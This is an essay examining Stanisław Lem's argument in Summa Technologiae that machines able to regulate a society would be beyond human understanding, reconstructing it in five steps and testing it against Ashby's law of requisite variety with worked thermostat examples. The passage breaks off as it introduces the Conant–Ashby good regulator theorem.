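# Lem's argument that a machine able to regulate society would be beyond its builders' understanding

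## Lem, cybernetics and the terms of the argument

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) was a Polish novelist and essayist, known abroad mostly for *Solaris* (1961). His *Summa Technologiae* (1964) is a book of philosophy about what technology could eventually make possible. In one chapter, he considered machines that might regulate an entire society and concluded that people could build them without being able to understand them.

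Lem came from Lwów, now Lviv in Ukraine, and studied medicine there and in Kraków. After the war, he attended a science seminar in Kraków that Mieczysław Choynowski ran for university research assistants. Polish academics had few foreign books at the time, so Choynowski requested some from institutions in Canada and the United States. Through these requests, Lem came to read *Cybernetics*, by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. He had little English and worked through it slowly with a dictionary, as he recalled in an interview quoted at length in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, Majewski's (2018) study of Lem's non-fiction. His most productive years followed the "Polish October" of 1956, a political thaw. SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław* counts seventeen books in about a dozen years, including *Summa*.

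The title of Lem's *Summa Technologiae* alludes to the *Summa Theologica* of Thomas Aquinas. Lem.pl's *Summa Technologiae*, a page on the writer's official site, describes the book as an attempt to build a secular body of knowledge that could compete with Aquinas's. It covers biological and technological evolution, civilisations elsewhere in the universe and artificial worlds. Antikythera's *Existential Technologies* quotes Lem calling the book "a dreadful text full of showing off".

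The fourth chapter of Lem's *Summa Technologiae* is titled "Intelectronics", a word coined from "intellect" and "electronics". On Lem's account, technology in its early stages protects a society from threats such as famine and epidemics, and each advance makes the next one easier. But discoveries pile up faster and faster, and eventually the society nears the point where human brains can no longer cope with the flow of information. Afflictor's *Our Society Will Approach An ‘Information Barrier’* gives "information barrier" as Lem's term for this point. Lem then asks what kind of machine could help. The chapter has sections on an "intelligence amplifier", the black box, the morality of homeostats and the dangers of "electrocracy", his word for rule by electronic machines.

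### Feedback and the vocabulary of control

Most of these words come from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Wiener coined the name in 1948 from the Greek for "helmsman", which is also the root of the English "governor". During the war he had worked on machinery for aiming anti-aircraft guns. He and his colleagues, who included engineers, biologists and doctors, noticed that the same mathematics described this machinery and parts of the human nervous system. Both corrected themselves by feedback, and both could go wrong by swinging back and forth around the target.

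A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room and compares it with a setting, say 20 degrees. If the room is colder, the thermostat switches the heater on, and once the room is warm enough, it switches the heater off. The result of each action thus feeds back into the next. The device needs no information about why the room went cold. An open window and a frosty night both lower the reading, and the same response deals with both, as long as the heater is strong enough. This method works poorly when there is a delay. If the thermometer hangs far from the radiator, the heater keeps running after the room is warm and stays off after it has gone cold, so the temperature swings instead of settling.

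A *regulator* is whatever acts on a system to keep chosen features of it within limits despite disturbances, and a *disturbance* is anything that would otherwise push those features out of their limits. In the example, the thermostat and heater together are the regulator, the temperature is the chosen feature and the open window is a disturbance. Someone has to choose the features and their limits. This hardly matters for a room, where the occupant sets the temperature, but for a society it is far from obvious who makes these choices or what they choose.

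A *homeostat* is a system that uses feedback to hold its important variables steady. Physiologists already used the word "homeostasis" for the way a body keeps its temperature and blood chemistry nearly constant. In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine to imitate this process and named it the Homeostat. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose movement sent current to the other units. When a disturbance pushed a magnet too far, a rotary switch in that unit stepped to a new setting, which changed how the unit responded to the others. The switching continued until the whole machine settled. Ashby designed this search but did not choose the wiring it ended on. Lem used "homeostat" far more broadly, for organisms, machines and societies. In his scheme, some homeostats also have a "second-order regulator", such as a brain, which can change the plan of action through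 learning; Gizmodo quotes the phrase in an article on *Summa*.

Ashby also supplied the measure on which the argument relies. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) he defined the *variety* of a set as the number of distinguishable states or actions in it. A heater that can only be on or off has a variety of two. When parts vary independently, their state counts multiply. Each of the Homeostat's four rotary switches had 25 positions, so together they could take 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 arrangements. Because such numbers grow quickly, Ashby often gave variety as a logarithm to base 2, in bits, which add for independent parts. Two states make 1 bit, four make 2 bits, and the Homeostat's switches make about 18.6 bits.

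Variety depends on which states an observer distinguishes. A thermometer marked in whole degrees from 10 to 25 has 16 possible readings, or 4 bits, while one marked in tenths over the same range has 151, or about 7.2 bits, even in the same room. Parts that move together also have less variety than independent parts, so two switches on a single lever have two joint states, not four. Anyone who claims that a society has "more variety" than a brain first has to settle which states to distinguish and how far the parts move together. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator's variety limits how far it can reduce the variety of outcomes.

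To an engineer, a *black box* is a device that people use through its inputs and outputs without knowing what happens inside. Most drivers treat a gearbox this way, though somebody at the factory knows how it works. Lem used the term in a stronger sense, for a device whose inner workings nobody knows, including its builders.

Lem used *algorithm* more narrowly than computer scientists do now. He meant a fixed, repeatable procedure, such as long division, that lets one predict every stage of a process. Computer scientists also apply the word to procedures that draw random numbers or adjust their own rules as data come in, and whose steps may be unpredictable. A computer may therefore be able to run a process that has no algorithm in Lem's sense.

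### Regulation in a planned economy

Regulating society was a realistic subject for a Polish writer in the 1950s, because the state planned the economy from the centre. Planners set output targets, ministries passed them down to factories, and factories reported back. In Wiener's terms, the planning apparatus was a regulator, the plan was its setting, and bad harvests or broken machines were disturbances.

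Majewski quotes a philosophical dictionary, published in Warsaw as late as 1955, that describes cybernetics as "a reactionary pseudoscience". Lem recalled a meeting in the early 1950s to decide whether his novel *The Magellan Nebula* could be published, where he was accused of smuggling cybernetics into it under the invented name "mechaneuristics". After 1956 the official line on cybernetics reversed within a few years. A Polish Society of Cybernetics began in 1962 with the economist Oskar Lange as its first chairman, and in the same year Lange published a book restating Marxist laws of social development in cybernetic language.

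Lem had already written his own book on the subject, the *Dialogues*, between 1954 and 1956. He published it in 1957, and Peter Butko's English translation followed only in 2021. Penguin Random House's *Dialogues* quotes his later description of the book as "conceived under the spell of cybernetics". Lem borrowed the form from the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, along with the characters Hylas, an enthusiast, and Philonous, the wiser of the two. Six of the eight conversations concern personal identity, consciousness and whether a machine could have a mind. The seventh and longest is about society.

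Philonous treats a society as a set of elements connected by feedback, and his main tool, in Majewski's summary, is the delayed reaction to a stimulus, as in the example of the badly placed thermometer. Suppose shops run short of winter boots in November. If factory managers learn of it in January and deliver in May, when nobody wants boots, they cut production and the next November's shortage is worse. Under capitalism, Philonous says, the most important delay is between a change in demand and the resulting change in supply, and it contributes to the cycle of boom and crisis.

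Central planning has its own delay, because information has to travel from the edge of the system to the centre and orders have to travel back, through layers of what Lem calls "switching stations". Officials make this worse by passing decisions upwards, so that too many feedback loops run through a small group of people and exceed its "information capacity". The usual remedy, enlarging the central administration, lengthens the paths further. Philonous compares the outcome to an organism without reflexes, which would have to attend consciously to its heartbeat, breathing and digestion and would have no attention left for anything else.

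Lem's argument concerns the limits of a regulator, and it is close to Ashby's concerns even where he does not count states. In the eighth dialogue, which comes closer still, Lem describes force and prohibition as ways of reducing individuals' "degrees of liberty" so that their collective behaviour becomes simpler. He adds that the more liberty people have, the harder it is to predict what a society will do. In Ashby's terms, a government that cannot increase its own variety can try to reduce the variety of the people it governs.

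Lem returned to the subject in an essay for the second edition, which he prepared in 1971. When a plan is physically impossible to carry out in full, he wrote, managers privately agree on which parts to fulfil and rely on personal connections to settle what the plan was supposed to decide. The central authority remains formally in charge but no longer knows the real state of the economy.

The reliability of the *Dialogues* on these points is open to dispute. In the 1971 preface, which opens the Japanese translation *対話* (Lem, 2026), Lem conceded that parts of the book were outdated but thought its second half less dated than its first. Decades later, in *Lem at Amazon*, he credited the book with "an enormous number of fulfilled prophecies", including the collapse of the command economy. Majewski agrees that the diagnosis of central planning was accurate but finds that the predictions in the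 last two dialogues did not come true at all. Owczarek (2018), in *Rozważania o filozofii umysłu na podstawie Dialogów Stanisława Lema*, objects to the habit of treating the attack on central steering as the book's whole point, and takes its main question to be whether a human consciousness could move to an electronic brain.

Wiener gives a more general reason for care. When friends urged him to extend his methods to economics and sociology, he thought their hopes false. He argued that precise science had succeeded where observers could stand well apart from what they observed, which nobody can do with a society. The later record in Poland partly supports him. Majewski reviews several books in which followers of cybernetics redescribed Polish history in terms of homeostats and feedback, and finds only vague metaphors. Lem used the vocabulary much more skillfully, but his argument risks the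 same vagueness wherever "complexity" or "variety" refers to nothing that anyone could count, even roughly.

In 1957 Lem was still hopeful, and his Philonous sketches a society free of harmful delays and expects science to bring it about. If central regulation fails because a handful of officials cannot handle the information, as Philonous argues, a machine with enough capacity might do better. Lem took that possibility seriously in *Summa Technologiae*, but his conclusion was less hopeful. He argues that an advanced society will come to need regulators so complex that people can build them but cannot understand them, and that people will supervise these regulators in name only.

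## What Lem wrote, and the argument in numbered steps

Lem never set out his argument in one place. Most of it is in the fourth chapter of *Summa Technologiae*, and one important sentence is in a note to the fifth. In the English edition, the section "The Black Box" begins on page 96 and "Doubts and Antinomies" on page 137, and more than half of the pages in between concern religious belief, machine minds and information theory. The five steps below and their numbering are therefore a reconstruction.

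1. Only a regulator of great variety can hold a system of great variety steady.
2. A technically advanced society needs regulators with more variety than a human brain has.
3. People can build a regulator of that kind, but nobody, its builders included, can understand it.
4. People who cannot understand the regulator cannot judge its decisions independently, so their supervision is nominal.
5. Growing complexity leaves an advanced society no real choice but to use such regulators.

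Step 1 is a general premise about regulators. Step 2 applies it to society, and follows only if a society varies in more ways than a brain can match. Step 3 combines a claim about engineering with a claim about knowledge, and step 4 states what follows for supervision. Step 5 depends on step 2 and on the premise that a society cannot keep itself simple enough for people to run; it does not follow from steps 3 and 4. Without step 5 the argument would only be a warning, since a society could accept the first four steps and decline to build the machines.

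### Matching the system

Step 1 is based on a sentence near the end of "The Black Box", where Lem writes that we know "only a very complex regulator will cope with a very complex system". He offers no proof there and cites nobody. He treats the claim as a reason to look for such regulators wherever they might be found, including in biochemistry and living cells.

Lem comes closer to giving a reason in the first note to chapter 5. The note is to a passage in the section "Before Chaos" where he follows Ashby in dividing machines into simple and complex ones. A few variables are enough to predict a simple machine. Two, the angle and the velocity, are enough for a hanged man considered only as a pendulum, but predicting a living man's behaviour takes an enormous number. How complex something is therefore depends partly on what one wants to know about it. In the note, Lem calls the brain's complexity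 "a necessary evil". The brain has to be complex because its environment is complex, and "only the great variability of the regulator" can cope with such an environment.

The same note contains a qualification that weakens the rest of the argument. Lem says a regulator does not have to take every parameter into account. The brain, for example, ignores the states of its own atoms, and could never act if it had to consider them all. So by his own reasoning, a regulator has to match only the variation that matters for its task, which may be a small part of the total.

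Two examples elsewhere in the book suggest the same conclusion. In a note to chapter 7, Lem borrows a "tortoise" from Ivakhnenko's book on technical cybernetics. It is a moving machine with no senses that carries a computer and a device for measuring how well the computer is working. When heat or vibration makes the computer work worse, the tortoise moves around until the reading improves, so it escapes even disturbances that its designer never thought of. Lem adds that the method fails if the problem is too complicated or the harm is delayed, as with radioactivity.

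The other example is a machine that feeds a person a complete artificial reality. In the sixth chapter Lem writes that such a machine need not be as complex as all the people it portrays combined, since one sleeping brain can dream a whole crowd. But it would need the complexity of a genius to portray Einstein. The example shows that Lem did not think a machine's complexity always had to equal the combined complexity of everything it deals with, although portraying people is a different task from regulating them.

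Lem states step 2 in "Doubts and Antinomies". He writes that as technology develops, regulation becomes so complex that a society has to use regulators with "a higher degree of variability than a human brain". He expects this in any sufficiently advanced country, whatever its political system, so socialist planning would not prevent it.

Lem supports step 2 by comparing society with the body. People stay alive because blood cells carry oxygen to billions of places at every moment, and the body has to keep an enormous number of such processes within narrow limits. A relatively simple civilisation, as Lem describes his own, can survive wide swings in its variables, such as an economic crisis in one place and hunger in another. A more complex one needs more regulation overall and can tolerate less local variation. He illustrates the danger with New York, where a power failure in Manhattan stopped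 the lifts and subway trains, whereas a medieval city needed only water and food.

The comparison makes it plausible that regulation gets harder as societies develop, but it does not show that the difficulty exceeds a brain's capacity. Lem gives no figure for the difficulty or the capacity. The reader has to supply that premise, along with a reason for comparing the regulator with one brain instead of many. In "The Black Box", Lem remarks that no living person understands all the devices in use, but that society as a whole does, because its members' partial knowledge adds up. If combined knowledge is enough to understand lifts and television sets, it may also be enough to regulate an economy.

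### Building without understanding

Lem argues for the first half of step 3, that people could build such a regulator, in "The Intelligence Amplifier". Ashby had proposed a machine that would multiply intelligence as a crane multiplies its operator's strength. Lem reckons that if the multiplier were as large as it is for strength, the result would be an IQ of about 10,000. But if the builder writes the machine's complete plan of action in advance, the plan limits the machine's intelligence, and the builder cannot write a plan cleverer than himself.

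Lem proposes doing without the plan. He describes an aquarium of single-celled organisms called ciliates, which swallow powdered iron with their food. A magnetic field outside the tank then changes how they swim. The field is the input and the movement is the output, so the experimenter has made a working system out of parts he could never diagram. Lem says someone had done this, though he admits that the system has no known use and that such trials had led to no breakthrough.

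He also compares two ways of crossing a ditch. A conventional engineer measures the local gravity and the strength of his muscles and works out the mechanics of the movement before he jumps. The unorthodox engineer jumps without calculating, and if he lands on the other side, he has solved the problem. His nervous system has done the equivalent of a great deal of mathematics, none of which he could write down. Lem wants the amplifier to work like this, turning inputs into good outputs without anyone, including its constructor, knowing how.

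His best evidence is that such devices already exist. In "The Black Box" he points out that people use their own brains without knowing how they work, and that evolution produced those brains without designs or calculations. This shows that a very complex system can arise without anyone understanding it, though not that engineers can produce one in a reasonable time. Lem raises this objection himself, noting that evolution took billions of years, and says he does not know how anyone should begin.

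Lem states the second half of step 3, that nobody can understand the regulator, more strongly from one section to the next. In "The Black Box", he says that the designer will not know the mathematical function that connects inputs with outputs, mainly because "it will not be necessary" rather than because finding out would be impossible. In the next section, "The Morality of Homeostats", he makes this ignorance part of the definition of a black box. Later, in "The Dangers of Electrocracy", he says that knowing is impossible: "No one knows its algorithm—and no one can know it."

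Having no need to understand a machine is very different from being unable to understand it. A driver who has no need to understand a gearbox could still learn how it works. Steps 4 and 5 require the claim that understanding is impossible. Defining a black box as something that nobody understands doesn't establish this, because it remains to be shown that a useful regulator has to be a black box.

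Lem supports that claim by arguing that an algorithm, in his narrow sense, lets one predict every stage of a process. But a society that finds itself in the same situation twice may behave differently the second time, and Lem thinks the same is true of brains and very large black boxes. He concludes that they have no algorithm that anyone could know. This seems a weak argument about understanding, because the people who make roulette wheels know how they work even though a wheel doesn't repeat itself either. Lem also concedes, in "Doubts and Antinomies", that whether a partly random or self-altering procedure counts as an algorithm depends on the definition one chooses.

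That section contains a better argument, which concerns size. Lem thinks machine thinking very probably could go beyond human limits. He rejects as unacceptable the more comfortable view that machines could surpass people only as a mathematics teacher surpasses his pupils, who can follow proofs they would never have found. On that view, people would always be able to see what the machines were doing and why.

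His reason is that a theory of a whole society would need a very large number of variables. If a machine produced such a theory as a system of equations, people would first have to learn the theory's language, and might then find its terms too long to hold in memory or the whole theory too long to read. Lem compares this with a bacterium, which would divide hundreds of times while somebody read a written copy of the information in it. The machine could simplify the theory, but he fears that every simplified version would lose something and still be too complicated. He recalls the fairy tale of a king who wants knowledge and receives a library carried by camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, then a few large books carried by a slave, all of which are too much for him.

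This argument is at least about the right kind of obstacle, since memory and time are real limits. However, it concerns a machine that produces theories, and the reader has to add the premise that understanding a regulator requires understanding a complete theory of what it regulates. Lem never proves that a regulator able to match the complexity of a society must be incomprehensible. His main examples, brains and societies, are very complex and poorly understood, but nobody designed them. Ashby could explain how every part of his Homeostat worked, although it had hundreds of thousands of switch arrangements and he did not know in advance which one it would settle on.

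### Supervision and necessity

Steps 4 and 5 come from the last third of "Doubts and Antinomies". Lem expects machines to take over managing production, distribution and research, first locally and then for countries, continents and the planet, with people appointed to check them. He states step 4 outright. Either the machines can handle no more variables than people can, in which case they are pointless, or they can handle more, and the people checking them cannot reach a decision of their own. He leaves unstated the premise that judging a decision means working through the variables behind it. People often judge decisions they could not have made, for instance by looking at the results, and the argument is incomplete without a reason why that would not be enough here.

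On step 5, Lem imagines a law against coordinating machines whose work a human controller could not assess, and dismisses it as "pure fiction". Once the economy demands more of these machines, he writes, "the limits of man's capacity will have to be crossed". He does not explain why a society could not accept a less efficient economy to keep one it can understand.

This is hard to reconcile with "Cybernetics and Sociology", some forty pages earlier, where Lem holds that regulating a whole society by machine is possible but undesirable, and that people should continue to make the decisions and plans. At the end of "Doubts and Antinomies", people may still make the final decisions, but they have learned from painful experience that the machine's advice is better than their own choices. The two passages don't strictly contradict each other, because a society can drift into something it would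 be wiser to avoid. But their tones differ enough that Lem may have written them at different times.

### When Lem wrote these passages

The current text of "Doubts and Antinomies" cannot date entirely from 1964. Lem cites a 1966 journal issue for an experiment by the Russian scholar Tichomirov, who recorded the eye movements of chess players. The remark about the power failure in Manhattan must also be later than the first edition of April 1964. It probably refers to the blackout of November 1965.

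The additions could belong to any of three later Polish editions of Lem's book, published in 1967, 1974 and 1984. The publisher labelled the 1967 edition "expanded", and it has 579 pages, compared with the 470 that one listing gives for the first edition. Differences in type or page size could account for some of the increase. SF Encyclopedia mentions only a 1974 revision. Okołowski (2003), in *Stanisław Lem*, cites the fourth edition, printed in Lublin in 1984, which a sale listing describes as an extended edition based on the 1974 text.

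The wording does not show which edition first included the remark about the blackout. Lem places the blackout "a few years ago", which is a slightly odd description of 1965 in a book printed in 1967 and a rather loose one in a book printed in 1974. If he added the remark for the 1984 edition, he could even have meant the New York blackout of 1977. The chess experiment was perhaps most likely added in the 1967 edition, because Lem would then have been citing recent research, but the two additions need not have the same date. Only a comparison of the printed Polish editions would settle when each was added.

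The sections on the black box look older. In "The Morality of Homeostats", Lem calls the thalidomide scandal "recent", and the manufacturer withdrew that drug in 1961. He also refers to the "new edition" of Wiener's *Cybernetics*, which also came out in 1961. It is therefore fairly safe to date steps 1 and 3 to 1964, at least as they appear in those sections. The dates of steps 2, 4 and 5 are less certain because their key sentences are in the section that Lem revised. The sentence about regulators with more variability than a brain comes shortly after the remark about Manhattan. Lem may have written that sentence in 1964 and added the Manhattan example later, or he may have written the whole passage later. The notes also include at least one later remark, which Joanna Zylinska, who translated the book, identifies as an addition to the fourth edition.

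### "Variability" and Ashby's "variety"

Zylinska's translation uses "complex" in the sentence from "The Black Box" and "variability" in the sentences from "Doubts and Antinomies" and the note to chapter 5. It doesn't use Ashby's word "variety" in any of the three passages. In ordinary English, something is variable if it changes a lot, while a set has variety if it contains many different things. A driver who turns the wheel at random is highly variable but doesn't regulate anything. Lem's sentences make sense only if "variability" means having many different responses available, which is close to what Ashby meant.

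The English translation alone does not show whether Lem used the Polish word that stands for Ashby's term. Polish writers usually call Ashby's law *prawo niezbędnej różnorodności*, where *różnorodność* means "diversity". Zylinska uses "diversity" in the section "Chaos and Order", where Lem describes knowledge as a restriction on diversity, since the more a person knows, the fewer events he thinks possible. This is very much Ashby's way of thinking. So "variability" may translate a different Polish word, or Zylinska may have translated the same word in two ways.

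The context points to Ashby in any case. The note to chapter 5 belongs to a passage that begins by naming him, and Lem cites *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in his notes to chapters 3 and 4. But Lem can't be relied on to use technical terms exactly. The critic Istvan Csicsery-Ronay, whom the Polish scholar Mariusz M. Leś quotes, thought that Lem "was not a careful reader of the positions he criticized", and Lem shows small signs of haste even where he was sympathetic. For example, he took Stafford Beer, a British cyberneticist whose work he discusses at some length, for an American. Step 1 is best read as Lem's informal version of a claim about variety, and Ashby's theorem may well support less than Lem suggests.

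## Ashby's law of requisite variety: what it proves and what Lem took from it

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, derives his law from a simple game between two players, D and R, who share a table of letters. D picks a row. R sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where they cross is the outcome. R wins if it is the letter he wants. D stands for the disturbances, R for the regulator, and the table for everything in the world that the regulator cannot change.

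A thermostat can serve as the regulator in this game. Suppose that on any night the cold would leave a room 0 to 11 whole degrees below its target, and that the heater has four settings, which add 0, 3, 6 or 9 degrees. That makes 12 disturbances and 4 responses. The entries below show how many degrees below the target the room ends up, with a minus sign if it is too warm.

| Cooling | Heater adds 0 | Heater adds 3 | Heater adds 6 | Heater adds 9 |
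|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | −3 | −6 | −9 |
| 1 | **1** | −2 | −5 | −8 |
| 2 | **2** | −1 | −4 | −7 |
| 3 | 3 | **0** | −3 | −6 |
| 4 | 4 | **1** | −2 | −5 |
| 5 | 5 | **2** | −1 | −4 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | **0** | −3 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | **1** | −2 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | **2** | −1 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | **0** |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 4 | **1** |
| 11 | 11 | 8 | 5 | **2** |

The bold entries show the strategy of using the highest setting that doesn't overheat the room. The room then always ends up 0, 1 or 2 degrees too cold, so 3 outcomes remain.

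No strategy can leave fewer than three outcomes. The entries in each column all differ, because at the same setting a colder night leaves a colder room. So if the regulator uses the same setting for two disturbances, it gets two different outcomes. With 4 settings for 12 disturbances, at least one setting must cover three or more disturbances, and it therefore produces at least three outcomes. To get a single outcome, the regulator needs a different setting for each of the 12 disturbances.

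The same counting works for any table in which no outcome occurs twice in a column. With *r* rows and *c* columns, at least *r*/*c* outcomes remain. This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summed up as "variety can destroy variety".

Ashby stressed that no experiment or invention could overturn the law, because it is a fact about arranging entries in a table. He compared it with the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. But the law applies only after somebody has listed the disturbances, responses and outcomes, and it sets only the minimum variety a regulator needs. A heater with 12 settings that add 20 to 31 degrees would have enough variety to hold the room perfectly steady, but at a temperature 20 degrees too high.

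### What lowers the requirement

Ashby's law depends on the condition that no outcome occurs twice in a column. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can manage with two drinks, because sherry suits both men.

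If an outcome can occur up to *k* times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls from *r*/*c* to *r*/(*kc*). Better insulation can have this effect on a room. Suppose that with thicker walls, nights that used to cool the room by 0 or 1 degrees both have the same effect, as do nights of 2 or 3 degrees, and so on up to 10 or 11. Then *k* is 2, and six settings are enough for a single outcome instead of 12. The walls block some of the variety without responding to anything, and a deep cellar whose temperature never changes needs no regulator.

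A wider range of acceptable outcomes also lowers the requirement. Ashby's regulator only has to keep the outcome within an acceptable set, such as the range of body temperatures an animal can survive. If the person in the room doesn't mind being up to 2 degrees cold, the heater with four settings is already a perfect regulator. When *w* outcomes are acceptable, each response can cover up to *w* disturbances, so the regulator needs at least *r*/*w* responses, which here is 12/3 = 4.

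Lem remarks that an advanced civilisation tolerates less local variation than a simple one, which means that its set of acceptable outcomes is narrower. That would increase the number of responses a regulator needs. But this number also depends on how many disturbances differ in their effects and how many die away by themselves, so a system with an enormous number of states may still need rather few responses.

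Ashby also assumes that R sees D's move before responding. In practice, a regulator is limited by the information it receives as well as by the actions it can take, because it has to use the same response for all the disturbances it can't tell apart. A heater with 12 settings has an effective variety of two if its thermometer registers only "warm" or "cold".

### Bits, entropy and channels

With variety in bits, the division turns into a subtraction. If V_D is the variety of the disturbances, V_R that of the responses and V_O that of the outcomes, then

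V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

In the heater example, the disturbances have 3.58 bits and the responses have 2, so the outcomes must have at least 1.58 bits, which again means at least 3 outcomes. If outcomes repeat up to *k* times in a column, the minimum is V_D − log *k* − V_R.

Ashby also proves a version for disturbances that are not equally likely. It uses entropy, a measure of average uncertainty from the information theory of the American mathematician Claude Shannon. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and that of a biased coin has less. The law becomes

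H(E) ≥ H(D) + H_D(R) − H(R).

H(E) is the uncertainty of the outcomes, H(D) that of the disturbances, and H(R) that of the regulator's responses. H_D(R) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once one knows the disturbance.

The proof starts by writing the joint uncertainty of D and R in two ways, so that H(D) + H_D(R) = H(R) + H_R(D). The condition about repeats becomes H_R(E) ≥ H_R(D), meaning that for someone who knows the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. So H(D) + H_D(R) is at most H(R) + H_R(E), which is the joint uncertainty of R and E and can't exceed H(R) + H(E). This gives H(D) + H_D(R) ≤ H(R) + H(E), and subtracting H(R) from both sides gives the law.

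The term H_D(R) accounts for the driver who turns the wheel at random. His responses vary a great deal, so H(R) is large. But knowing the road doesn't help predict them, so H_D(R) is just as large and the two cancel. Variety in a regulator's responses helps only if the responses depend on the disturbances, a condition that Lem's phrase about the "great variability" of a regulator leaves out.

Entropy is an average, so the requirement looks lower when most nights are alike. If half the nights bring no cooling and the other 11 possibilities are equally common among the rest, H(D) falls from 3.58 bits to about 2.73. But a regulator that must hold the target exactly every night still needs all 12 settings, however rare the coldest nights are.

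The difference H(R) − H_D(R) measures how much information the responses carry about the disturbances. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity as a communication channel limits how well it can regulate. Shannon's tenth theorem sets the same kind of limit on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), Ashby explains that he saw the connection only after finding the law.

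Ashby's exercises illustrate the limit with a general who faces ten enemy divisions. Each division can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or 10 million in all. Ten signallers bring him intelligence, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at 2 bits per letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of what he would need for complete regulation. He can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day, so he can't counter everything the enemy might do, however clever he is.

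In the other exercise, the bridge of a ship can signal one of nine speeds to the engine room every five seconds and set the wheel to one of fifty positions every second, which together come to about 6.3 bits per second. Since experience shows that this is normally enough to keep a ship safe, Ashby asks the reader to estimate an upper limit for the disturbances that threaten it. The sea has far more states than 6.3 bits per second could describe, but almost none of the differences between them require a different response from the helmsman. Lem makes the same point when he remarks that the brain ignores the states of its atoms.

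Ashby also applied the law to politics, writing that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly described as total, amounted by the law to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He admitted that this claim still needed testing, but it is plausible for what one man can do in person. A dictator's officials add their own capacity, but then the regulator is the whole administration. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby’s law of requisite variety*, is sceptical of extending the law in this way and calls its use for institutions and nations "more art than science".

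### Where Lem goes beyond the theorem

Ashby's theorem is about variety, not complexity, but Lem writes that a very complex system needs a very complex regulator. Suppose the heater now has 12 settings that add 0 to 11 degrees. The table has 12 rows and 12 columns, no outcome repeats within a column, and the regulator needs its full variety of 12 to hold the room at the target. It can do this by following one rule that a child could understand, which is to add as many degrees as the cold takes away.

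Ashby's book includes a similar case, though only as an exercise. The outcome is E = R − 2D, where R is the regulator's response, D is the disturbance, and all three are whole numbers. To keep the outcome at 37, the regulator uses the rule R = 2D + 37. If D can be any number from one to a million, the regulator needs a million different responses, or about 20 bits of variety, but the rule still fits on one line.

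These rules are short because their tables have a pattern. If somebody shuffled a table of a million disturbances so that each still had one correct response but no pattern connected disturbances to responses, the regulator would need a list with a million entries, though its variety would still be about 20 bits. The shuffling would increase the table's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that specifies every correct response. This measure is closer than variety to what people usually mean by "complex".

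A regulator can also have little variety and still be hard to understand. A jury that can only convict or acquit has a variety of two, but how it reached its verdict may be unknown to everyone outside the room. We can therefore infer very little from a regulator's variety about whether anyone can understand it.

Others have also conflated variety and complexity. Berrisford notes that social systems thinkers often use both words, and that Ashby defined a system's complexity as its variety. Under that definition, Lem's sentence is roughly Ashby's law without its conditions. In step 3 of Lem's argument, however, "complex" has to mean something that people can't follow, and the law doesn't justify that change of meaning.

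A defender of Lem could reply that a society is much more like the shuffled table than the heater. The right response to a bank run, for example, may depend on debts, rumours and habits that no short rule covers. This may well be true, but it doesn't follow from Ashby's theorem and needs its own evidence about how societies work. The law supports step 1 only for variety, and only where the disturbances require different responses.

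### The intelligence amplifier

The law seems to create a problem for anyone who wants to build a regulator better than himself. If the designer has to specify every response, he has to supply all the variety, and the machine can't do anything he couldn't have worked out. Ashby thought selection offered a way round this.

For Ashby, solving a problem was largely a matter of selecting the right option from many. Selection can be measured in bits, and picking the one right option out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. A designer can build a machine to do the picking by trying one option after another until one passes a test. He supplies the test and the means of searching, and the machine does the rest of the selecting.

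If only one of the Homeostat's 390,625 switch arrangements had been stable, Ashby would have had to supply all 18.6 bits of selection to set the switches by hand. Instead he supplied only the stepping mechanism, and the remaining selection came from trials, each of which tested an arrangement against the machine's surroundings. The law of requisite variety still holds because the trials supply information that the designer doesn't have, just as a crane obeys the law of conservation of energy because its engine supplies energy that the operator doesn't have.

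In the preface to *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby mentions hierarchies of regulators that make such amplification possible. He saw the same arrangement in animals. An animal's genes don't contain the right response to every situation it will meet. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a page of notes on his work, quotes him as saying that the genes instead provide a mechanism that "will inevitably tend to adapt" to whatever environment acts on it. The genes supply a little selection, and learning supplies much more.

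At one trial per second, the machine would take about four and a half days to go through all 390,625 arrangements. If each of the four switches had its own independent test, the machine could set them one by one in at most 100 seconds. A machine with eight such switches and no separate tests would need about 4,800 years. Selection by trial works well on problems that can be split into separately testable parts, and very badly on other problems.

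Lem compared a builder who wrote out the amplifier's whole plan in advance to someone lifting himself by his own hair. He thought the problem would look insoluble as long as engineers insisted on a mathematical theory of the machine before they built it. This objection is fair to ordinary programming but hardly affects Ashby's method, which avoids writing out the plan. Lem's figure of 10,000 for the amplifier's IQ is also harder to interpret than he suggests, because an IQ score ranks a person among other people, and multiplying it by a hundred doesn't describe anything.

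Lem and Ashby differ more seriously over how much the designer would know. Lem's amplifier is a black box even to its constructor, whereas the designer of a machine like the Homeostat knows its parts and can read the switch positions once it has settled. He can learn nearly everything about the machine from four switches, but might learn very little from billions. That difficulty would come from the machine's size and how its parts interact, not from selection alone.

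### The good regulator theorem

Six years after *Summa Technologiae*, Ashby and the American engineer Roger Conant published a theorem that seems much closer to what Lem needed. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims to show that successful regulation requires making a model. If that were right, a good regulator of a society would have to contain a model of it, and would presumably be very complex itself.

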